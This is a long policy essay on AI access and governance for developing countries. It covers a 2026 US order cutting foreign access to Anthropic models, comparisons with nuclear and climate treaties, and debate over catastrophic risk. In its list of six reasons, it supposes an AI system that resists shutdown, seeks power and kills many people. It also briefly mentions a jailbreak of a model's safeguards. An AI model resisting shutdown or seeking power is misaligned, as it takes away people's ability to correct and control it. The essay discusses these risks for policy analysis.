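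India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, in Washington on 24 June. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," Krishnan said afterwards, in ANI's *India seeks assurance from US against abrupt AI technology cutoffs*. Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* reported that American officials assured him they would not cut off access once they had provided it, and that he said India would have to wait and see. The assurance was spoken, and Helberg did not repeat it in public. It covered only access already provided, so it gives India no claim to the next model. Two days later, Lutnick did not publish a list of the institutions he had approved, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described all of them as American.

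Krishnan concluded from Covid that a country should not depend on one source of supply. He wanted "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources" for a range of technologies, according to PTI's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026). His argument does not depend on the claim that Americans were hoarding, since a supplier with good intentions can also fail. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, was sceptical of a race to match the American models. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he said India had better uses for tens of billions of dollars and urged organisations to adopt smaller open-source models, both Indian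 and Chinese.

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was concerned about the precedent, though she noted that few African institutions could have come to depend on a model that was only days old. African governments learned of the order from the news, had nobody to appeal to and had almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on. She also saw a weakness in the popular proposal to require companies to run their models on servers inside the country. American export law generally applies to the company and the technology wherever the servers are, so a server in Nairobi would not protect Kenyan users if the US parent company had to obey an order. In her view, buying Chinese systems would replace one dependency with another. She concluded that African governments should negotiate access as a bloc, because local capacity could take five to ten years to build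 and governments are making decisions about access now.

### Testing the gatekeeping charge

The gatekeeping charge can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. Governments justify controls on AI by appealing to safety.
2. The controls fall on outsiders.
3. The controls preserve the lead of the country that imposes them.
4. Safety is therefore a pretext.

American officials appealed to safety in June, but only in a narrow form. They spoke of national security, cyberattacks and the diversion of technology to hostile militaries, and did not mention loss of control or the other dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley. The cyber risk was well documented in Anthropic's figures on serious flaws, and it alarmed governments such as India's. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis in the public record for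 the worry about foreign military intelligence.

The same lawyers called the order's reach "without precedent". Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had told companies for years that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely defence, that a rival could copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, but doubts that this makes ordinary use an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers.

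The order's wording supports the claim that the controls fall on outsiders, but it did not single out the Global South. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* noted that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. Foreigners working inside the United States also lost access, including some of the people who had built the models.

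On 26 June the dividing line changed from nationality to employer. Lutnick exempted the approved institutions and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could then use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the bank's software, while an Indian engineer at a bank in Mumbai could not. Distrust of foreigners does not easily explain this difference. The reason may have been security, since Washington can more easily supervise companies on its own territory, but the exemption still put American institutions ahead of those in the rest of the world.

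There is little evidence that the order preserved the American lead. *Anthropic's move to India* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026) reports that during the shutdown the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese rivals time to catch up. These are signs of a short-term loss, the opposite of what a government protecting its companies would want, though the popularity of Chinese models on one service may have had other causes, such as price.

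American officials talked openly about staying ahead. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A spokesman said the department had been working to keep America the global leader while protecting its security. Supporters of the gatekeeping charge can fairly quote both men, but both were explaining why the government had lifted the controls. This suggests they thought selling American AI abroad, rather than withholding it, would keep the country ahead. Kratsios's offer of US technology in New Delhi rested on the same idea.

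Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that safety is a pretext, because a control can respond to a real danger and also help the country that imposes it. If every official involved had cared only about Chinese hackers, the order would still have taken a defensive tool away from Indian banks, and the exemptions of 26 June would still have given American banks a head start. Showing a pretext would require evidence about motive, such as evidence that officials knew the danger was trivial or kept the controls after it had been dealt with.

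The evidence on whether safety was the real motive is mixed. Commerce ended the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so they were not targeting Anthropic alone. But the jailbreak may have been minor, and Lutnick's letter gave no reason for applying the rule worldwide. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Business Standard columnist thought it possible that the administration was strong-arming a company it disliked. If so, safety was a pretext in a domestic dispute, and other countries were not the target.

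A weaker form of the gatekeeping charge concerns only the effect of safety rules, not the intent behind them. The June order supports this form for the few days when only American institutions could use Mythos 5. The strongest complaint, though, is about procedure, and a government can make it without deciding whether Washington was sincere. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the formal sign-off they would give for an ordinary licence. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In May the G77 had asked for governments to examine restrictions on technology flows carefully, but foreign governments could not examine this one because they had no notice, stated reasons or way to appeal.

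### Encryption, chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States also restricted strong encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it, on security grounds in the 1990s, when it classified the technology as a munition. American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad or left foreign markets. Abdillahi credits the end of these controls to open-source alternatives, commercial demand and joint pressure from European countries, which won freer trade for themselves first. African states benefited later and had little influence on the outcome. Encryption is a clearer case of outsiders getting a worse product than the Claude cut-off, because the restrictions lasted much longer than 18 days and companies built them into what they sold.

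The chip controls on China have also limited what Chinese companies can offer developing countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. It would have capped chip exports country by country, and it extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, the government estimated that fewer than five models were large enough to be covered, and officials would by default have denied licences for countries that were not US allies. Most of the G77 would have been in that group.

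The charge of gatekeeping fits the Diffusion Rule better than the June order, because the rule would have ranked countries before anyone had found a danger in a particular model. Its defenders could answer that a published rule lets buyers plan. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect, and complained that it had "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the administration applied a harsher restriction to allies and non-allies alike. The older controls on nuclear suppliers raise similar questions about who decides.

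China may soon add controls of its own. The Business Standard column cites reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models, and that legal scholars have discussed a law that could keep such models in the country. The columnist says past trade restrictions in the name of security were mostly disguised protectionism, but thinks AI may be different because controls would give up the economic power China has been gaining from cheap models. Whatever the motive, controls could cut off countries that moved to Chinese models in June from the best of them.

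### Would a slowdown freeze the ranking of countries?

Some of the leading companies want to go further than controls on access and slow the technology itself. Chatham House noted that in June Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause on AI development, which the Trump administration would not accept. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to coordinate on the speed of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A developing country might suspect a trick here too, because the companies asking everyone to stop would be the ones now in front.

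But a slowdown would work in the opposite way from the June order. Commerce restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next one. Chatham House also argues that blocking a model just before release does not slow the frontier. A slowdown would limit the leading developers and could leave everyone else's access unchanged. If the leader's models improve by ten points a year on some scale and a follower's by six, the gap grows by four points a year. If an agreement held the leader to three points while the follower kept its pace, the gap would shrink by three points a year.

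A slowdown among the leaders may also slow developing countries, because many of them get better AI by buying or downloading what the leaders make. Better AI would reach their hospitals and schools later. The agreement could also freeze the ranking if it applied the same ceiling on computing power to everyone, or required a licence that only rich companies could afford. The leaders would then keep their customers, data centres and experience, while newcomers lost the chance to overtake them. Whether a slowdown narrows the gap or fixes it in place depends on whom the limits bind and whether countries below the ceiling may still build up to it.

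Verification is a further problem, because someone has to check that developers really have slowed down. Chatham House points out that the June order shut out foreign AI safety institutes as well as ordinary customers. If US officials decide which foreign testers may examine US models, the other parties to an agreement would have to take the US government's word that US companies were complying.

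Statements by officials from developing countries in September relate only indirectly to a slowdown. BRICS leaders, meeting in New Delhi the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, promised to mitigate "potential risks", but that promise did not commit them to a slower pace. At the UN Security Council, China asked for restrictions on AI. Its request is compatible with a slowdown that binds the United States, and such a slowdown would also have to bind a few other countries, including China.

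India's position is the best documented, though it predates the September calls. Krishnan said in June that it was "not yet time" to regulate AI and that the government would not hesitate to do so when the time came. When Sitharaman compared Mythos to the threat of war, her government asked for access to the model so that Indian banks could find the flaws in their own systems before an attacker did. It did not ask Anthropic to stop building such models.

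## Nuclear and climate treaties as models for AI

Developing countries have lived for half a century with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which, for the sake of safety, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members to doing without them. The climate treaties are based on the idea that the countries that did most to cause a problem should do most to solve it. Advocates of international rules for AI borrow from both. Those who worry about severe risks mostly turn to the nuclear model, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Governments with a development-first position have more to gain from the climate model, which gives poorer countries lighter duties and a claim to money.

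### The nuclear bargain

The NPT sorts its members by date. A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The treaty contains three main promises:

- States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them and will accept inspections (Articles II and III).
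- Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to do so will help others obtain it (Article IV).
- Members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check only the promise by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and no amount for the assistance it promises with peaceful nuclear technology. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, down from several times that number in the 1980s.

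The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects countries' nuclear material. It grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, in which he offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to make sure that its help does not serve military ends. For an inspection, a government first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and measure the material, install seals and cameras, and check that the records match the stock. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb.

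The agency helps its members with cancer treatment, crop breeding, water management and nuclear power. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that the agency treats safety as a development asset because it builds safety standards into training and infrastructure. They contrast this with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, a failure they blame on neglect of local risks. Corruption allegations and the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 also helped stop the plant, so its failure does not clearly support their argument.

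The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, while most of its technical assistance depends on voluntary contributions. The G77's members in Vienna, where the agency is based, have long asked for assistance money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". The bloc used almost the same words about AI in May 2026.

The last part of the system is control by suppliers. Under Article III, members may export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if inspections apply. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Importing countries have no vote in the group. It can therefore limit in practice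 what Article IV promises, and developing countries have complained about this for decades.

### Why India stayed out

India took part in the NPT negotiations and wanted a treaty that also put real obligations on the nuclear powers. It refused to sign the final treaty and has never joined. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In a passage quoted in the blog post *India and China and Nuclear Politics* (2019), he wrote that without universal disarmament India "could scarcely accept" a regime that divided countries arbitrarily. The same post quotes the political scientist T.V. Paul, who objected that the NPT gives rising powers no way to become recognised nuclear states. He argued that the treaty is based on the assumption that no new great powers will appear, and that five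 centuries of history contradict this.

India's principled objection to the treaty also matched its interests, since China, its rival and neighbour, had tested a bomb in 1964. Most developing countries faced no such threat and joined. Besides the promise of technology, their neighbours' restraint gave them a good reason to do so. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only cause, but an unequal order can still make its weaker members safer.

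India later got much of what it had been denied. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India opened its civilian facilities to inspectors and kept its weapons. The system is unequal in a second way, because a smaller country could hardly have negotiated that exemption.

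### An atomic agency for AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI spread in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General, among others, took it up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA", according to NDTV. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules because they combine legal commitments with inspection.

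Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the fullest version of the nuclear model. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether developers follow them, and promote research and access. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would press countries to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, a rule he takes from Article III of the NPT. A country that came into compliance could buy chips again.

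Belfield thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Each sensitive good that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies in a handful of allied countries. Chips also lose value fast, so a country cannot escape the controls by stockpiling them. He would limit the rules to the best chips, fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made. He assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and admits that the plan would make less sense otherwise.

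Other proposals put more weight on what members would receive, and Hatz describes two of them. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's speech, would have states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny key inputs to countries outside the arrangement. "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a system for sharing benefits.

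### Fears of a second two-tier system

Belfield concedes that critics may see his chip agreement, like the NPT, as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. He expects trouble from large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He answers that existing export controls simply cut some countries off, while his agreement would give them a way back in. This is a fair point about China, but it is much less persuasive to a country that can buy chips today and would need a new regulator before it could buy more. He also expects the agency to begin among US allies, without China, so the early members would write the standards that everyone else had to meet.

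Writers who focus on the Global South are more worried. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could create a system of verification that developing countries "can use but cannot govern". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the IAEA as strong on accountability, because inspection reports go to a board that can refer violations to the Security Council. But it rates the regime poorly on domination, because the Council's five permanent members have the weapons they deny to others. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA's board reserves some seats for countries with advanced nuclear programmes. Copying that board for AI would raise the same problem, because it would favour the United States and China.

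South Asian commentators make the point in terms of who owns AI and who writes its rules. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, asks whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* accepts that common safety standards are necessary, but warns that access to markets and technology could come to depend on standards written by the countries with the strongest models. In Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, Sundeep Waslekar, who runs a think tank in Mumbai, calls for India to rally the Global South behind an agreement that includes a global cap on computing power. A cap on every country would be close to India's old demand for universal disarmament, but Paul's objection applies if the cap lets the current leaders keep what they have already built.

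The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how much the order of steps matters. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, but it would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, attribute the Soviet refusal to the belief that the plan would cement American dominance. They expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

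AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives a different reason for rejecting the comparison: it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. India's guidelines take a similar approach, leaving AI to sector regulators.

### The climate bargain

The UN's 1992 climate convention introduced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means of dealing with it. The convention listed the industrialised countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions, and the richest of them that also had to help pay for action elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries only.

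The climate treaties' lists separating developed from developing countries became outdated. China, on the developing side, became the world's largest emitter, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country set its own target. It keeps differentiation between rich and poor countries as a general principle and in the duty of rich countries to provide finance.

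In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count they mobilised about $83 billion in 2020 and did not pass the target until 2022. Most of the public share came as loans, which recipients must repay. In 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion that developing countries had asked for. India's delegate objected as soon as the chair declared the deal adopted.

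Loss and damage means climate harm that emissions cuts and adaptation do not prevent, such as land lost to the sea. Small island states first asked for help with it in 1991. Rich countries resisted, fearing legal liability, and under the decision adopted with the Paris Agreement, the relevant article gives no basis for compensation claims. Governments agreed on a fund in 2022. Early pledges totaled roughly $700 million, far less than the damage a single large flood can cause.

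Governments also share a scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its authors assess published research, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings later.

### How AI proposals copy the climate model

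The World Internet Conference's 2025 report cites the climate principle of differentiated duties in proposing that countries' obligations on AI should depend on their level of development. The G77 took a similar position in Geneva, endorsing safety principles on condition that countries receive support to apply them.

The proposed Global Fund on AI is the counterpart to treaty finance. The Telegraph India's *AI and multilateralism* puts the UN's proposal at $3 billion, to pay for AI capacity in the Global South. Belfield reports that before the Paris summit, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries, following a recommendation by France's national AI commission. That mechanism resembles a levy more than a donation, and would have been closer to what the G77 wants, but the Paris statement does not mention it.

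Governments have copied the scientific panel more readily than any other part of the nuclear and climate regimes. In 2019 the G7 discussed an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023). That plan became the Global Partnership on AI, and the UN's Scientific Panel followed six years later. The UN Panel's experts work faster than the IPCC's and do not negotiate their findings with governments. The drawback is that governments can pick among the findings, as the G77 did in July.

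AI proposals have mostly left out loss and damage. None of the G77's four requests in Geneva was for compensation, although poorer countries could suffer heavily from AI-enabled attacks. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. AI was not the cause, but a future attack of that size might use a frontier model made abroad. Costa Rica would then need to establish which model the attackers used and whether its developer had been careless. Nuclear law offers a better starting point than climate law. Some legal regimes for nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable up to a limit and require insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz notes that Trout has studied these regimes as a precedent for AI catastrophes.

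The table compares the two systems with the main proposals for AI.

| | Nuclear | Climate | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Uranium, plutonium and the equipment for processing them | Greenhouse gas emissions | Advanced chips, very large training runs, release of dangerous models |
| Who caused the problem | The states that built the first bombs | Mainly countries that industrialised early | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, with no agreed way to measure responsibility |
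| Who pays | All IAEA members for inspections; voluntary donors for most assistance | Rich countries, with others encouraged to contribute | Voluntary donors, or a levy that governments have not agreed |
| What the poorer side gets | Technical help, neighbours without the bomb, a promise of disarmament | Lighter duties, finance, technology, a small fund for damage | Access to chips if compliant; perhaps training and a $3 billion fund |
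| How compliance is checked | Inspectors compare stocks with records | Countries report and experts review, without penalties | Chip registries, data centre audits and model tests, mostly untried |

### Where the analogies fail

Nuclear inspection depends on scarcity. Diverting 25 kilograms of enriched uranium leaves the stock 25 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing trained weights has no close nuclear parallel. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear inspectors know what to count, while AI capabilities have no equivalent unit, so an AI agency copied from the nuclear one could reproduce its form without its "epistemic foundation".

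Belfield answers that training a model takes physical infrastructure, even though the finished model is intangible. He expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, which inspectors could hardly overlook. This is a good argument for monitoring the leading developers before they finish a model, but such monitoring does little once a developer has published the weights or a rival has trained a smaller model on the original model's outputs.

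Easy copying also has an advantage for poorer countries that is easy to miss when comparing AI to nuclear technology. Reactor fuel given to Ghana cannot also go to Peru, but both countries can have the same AI model. Sharing AI's benefits could therefore be much cheaper than sharing nuclear energy, apart from the cost of the machines that run the models.

Climate negotiators can argue from each country's total past emissions, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the historical total from fossil fuels and the whole of Africa for about 3%. AI risk has no comparable total, because the most severe harms have not happened and may never happen. Computing power is the obvious substitute. If governments divided the $3 billion fund by share of computing power, using the UN Panel's figures for 2025, the United States would pay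 $2.25 billion, China $450 million and everyone else $300 million. But this would measure capacity, so a careful company with many chips would owe more than a reckless one with few. It would also require China to pay, although China negotiates alongside the G77. Whether China should pay has also divided climate talks for years.

The hardest problem is that AI's benefits and dangers come from the same models. Climate finance can avoid this, since a solar plant both supplies electricity and reduces emissions. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel, usually enriched to below 5%, from weapons-grade uranium at around 90%, though the same centrifuges can make both. An AI model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. The June cut-off began with a dispute over whether Anthropic's filters had kept those two uses apart. A general right to peaceful use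 of AI, modelled on Article IV, would therefore be much harder to reconcile with controls on the strongest models. A right to receive help with testing, or to use good models below the frontier, would be easier to defend.

In climate talks, small island states ask richer countries for money, but they also press harder than almost anyone for deep cuts in emissions. In AI talks, the G77 has asked for money but not for comparable limits on AI development.

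### If the promised assistance comes late

The nuclear precedent suggests that existing commitments would mostly hold. Disarmament is decades behind what many members expected in 1968, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Members have shown their resentment in other ways. Brazil has refused the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, partly on the ground that the nuclear powers have not kept their disarmament commitments. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. This suggests that members of an AI treaty would keep their original promises but block every later attempt to tighten the rules. That would be a serious problem because AI rules would need frequent updating. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding, a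 period in which AI developers would release several generations of models.

Members would also have less reason to stay in an AI agreement. NPT members stay partly because they don't want their neighbours to have the bomb. A government that cannot train a frontier model gives up little by promising not to, and gains little from a neighbour's identical promise. If chips or training arrived late, it could turn to Chinese suppliers and open models, an option that nuclear importers rarely had.

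The climate precedent suggests a slower and quieter outcome. The 1992 convention states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether rich countries deliver finance and technology. Many developing countries also made part of their Paris targets conditional on support. When the money is late, they stay in the talks but do less, and each new round becomes an argument over the last pledge. An AI agreement on these lines might gain 150 signatures but produce only a few dozen working regulators. The G77's condition on safety principles already gives its members a reason to wait.

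Late AI assistance would still have value, because the cost of a given level of ability has fallen quickly and the same budget would buy more after five years. By then, however, ministries would have chosen suppliers and other governments would have settled the standards.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone is the encouraging precedent. It gave developing countries ten more years to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and since the early 1990s a fund financed by assessed contributions from rich countries has covered developing countries' agreed extra costs. The treaty states that poorer members' ability to comply depends on this help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to clear science, available substitutes and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive. AI has no agreed science of severe risk, and no safe substitute does the same job as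 a dangerous model. Only the financial arrangements would be easy to copy. For instance, assessed contributions could pay for a regulator's testing staff, and the regulator's duties could start when the money arrives.

The AI companies' recent proposals cover the inspection half of the IAEA's work but not the assistance half. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards, verification, the reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Global Fund on AI, which would provide the assistance, still has no money.

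## Whether catastrophic AI risk is a rich-country concern

The testing standards and verification that Amodei asked the Security Council for would take money and officials' time in every country that joined. Many people in developing countries doubt that severe AI risk deserves either. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, told a roundtable in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, "The chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). He called research on rogue models important but put the chance of such events at "nil". He considered threats to democracy and social harmony far more likely and "less prioritized".

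Thigo objected that catastrophic AI risk is a rich-country concern, although his government belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, puts more weight on what would be lost through caution. In *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, he called AI "probably the one opportunity to leapfrog" and said India had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety" in planning its summit.

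Lehuedé, then at the University of Cambridge, wrote before the Bletchley summit that neither its participants nor its concerns reflected the global character of AI. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, says in D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism* that "pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair". Her examples are Afghan women who study with chatbots because the Taliban have shut them out of school, and children whose parents cannot help with homework. Arora also wants protection against deepfakes and predatory design, so she objects more to talk of doom than to safety itself.

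The objection depends on four premises:

- Urgent needs come first. Rich countries discuss existential risk while parts of sub-Saharan Africa lack electricity, as Wiaterek, in *New Global Governance Window*, points out. Governments also have little to spend. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that high public debt leaves them few funds for costly AI policies.
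- Poorer countries have little influence over frontier developers. The G77 has asked for more democratic global institutions since the 1960s, and Wiaterek finds that it has had little success.
- The risks are speculative, while hunger, disease and biased software are already here.
- Attention is scarce. Thigo said that African governments lack AI policies and trained staff, and that many of his colleagues think AI means ChatGPT.

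### Six reasons to care anyway

The fullest reply comes from Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They leave China and Singapore out of the Global South. In most of their reasons, a new capability makes an existing weakness worse:

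1. *A harsher economy.* Many poorer countries compete through cheap labour. Companies that now send IT support and telemarketing abroad could bring the work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to factory work. Most of the gains would go to the countries that own the technology.
2. *Deadlier wars.* Autonomous weapons make it politically cheaper to start a war and let small groups carry out large attacks. Armed groups in poor countries could get them from foreign backers, as factions in Sudan reportedly did with drones, or from smugglers. AI might also guide untrained people through making a biological weapon.
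3. *Lasting authoritarian rule.* A government could have AI agents watch its opponents continuously, and machines would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order. Courts, privacy laws and civil-society groups are often too weak to stop it.
4. *Manipulation.* People in developing countries tend to trust technology more and have had less schooling, so a persuasive system could mislead them more easily.
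5. *Cultural subordination.* Models learn mostly from Western text and from human feedback that carries Western judgements. Training them further on local data would change little.
6. *Mass death.* A system that pursues goals its makers did not intend might resist shutdown, seek power and kill very many people, possibly everyone.

Abungu and colleagues think national rules alone would do little about these dangers, because users can get around website blocks, as they do in China, and the data centres may be abroad. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments while the systems are still being built.

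Only some of the six reasons answer the objection. The first five mostly describe present harms getting worse, and Thigo could accept all five and still call rogue AI science fiction. Only the passage on biological weapons and the sixth reason clearly concern the dangers that governments called catastrophic at Bletchley. The evidence for the fourth reason is also mixed, because the surveys supporting it conflict with the 2021 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll.

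The third reason is persuasive because the danger already exists in a milder form. Abungu and colleagues cite the surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. But the argument is awkward for diplomacy, because the governments that would have to raise the danger at the UN include those most likely to cause the harm.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A later paper from two of the same researchers' institutions, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), tries to define severe AI risk in Africa more precisely. It treats risk as the combination of a hazard and a society's exposure and vulnerability to it. It defines a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs 5% of a country's GDP. The harm must also happen too fast for ordinary institutions to cope, and frontier AI must have been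 necessary for harm on that scale.

The 5% figure matters because leading developers measure economic damage in absolute terms. Ireri and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. In a country with a $50 billion economy, a 5% loss would be $2.5 billion, and even losing a full year's output would not reach the companies' thresholds. The policies count deaths equally everywhere, but by excluding purely economic disasters in poor countries, they define catastrophic risk partly as a rich-country concern.

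An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, also argues that vulnerability and exposure help determine which threats are existential. If so, an event that a rich country would survive could ruin a poor one. Poor countries' governments would then have more reason to plan for severe risks, although the risks most important to them might differ from those on the frontier-risk agenda.

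### Where harm would fall harder

Among the ways AI could cause harm, cyberattacks have the best evidence of what AI can do. Project Glasswing's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and attackers with a similar model could look for the same flaws. The evidence that poorer countries would suffer more is good but indirect. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which AI did not cause, did nearly half the damage needed to meet Ireri and colleagues' threshold. There is less evidence that frontier models have already caused damage on this scale in a poor country, so the case depends on combining AI's proven ability to find flaws with poorer countries' known weakness.

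Engineered disease could kill far more people, but the evidence on AI's role is weaker. Abungu and colleagues rely here on work published between 2004 and 2023, which predates current models. More recently, Ireri and colleagues cite a review by METR, a US group that tests AI systems, which found that biological threats are among the severe risks developers name most often. The review is evidence that developers are worried, but a health minister can't use it to judge how likely an attack is.

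There is stronger evidence that poorer countries would be more vulnerable to a pandemic. By the end of 2021, only about one in ten Africans had been fully vaccinated against Covid, compared with roughly seven in ten people in rich countries. Vaccines for a new disease would probably reach Africans late too. But the strength of health systems alone does not determine who would die. African countries recorded fewer Covid deaths per person than Europe, partly because their populations are younger and partly because they failed to record many deaths. A disease designed to kill the young would remove the advantage of a younger population.

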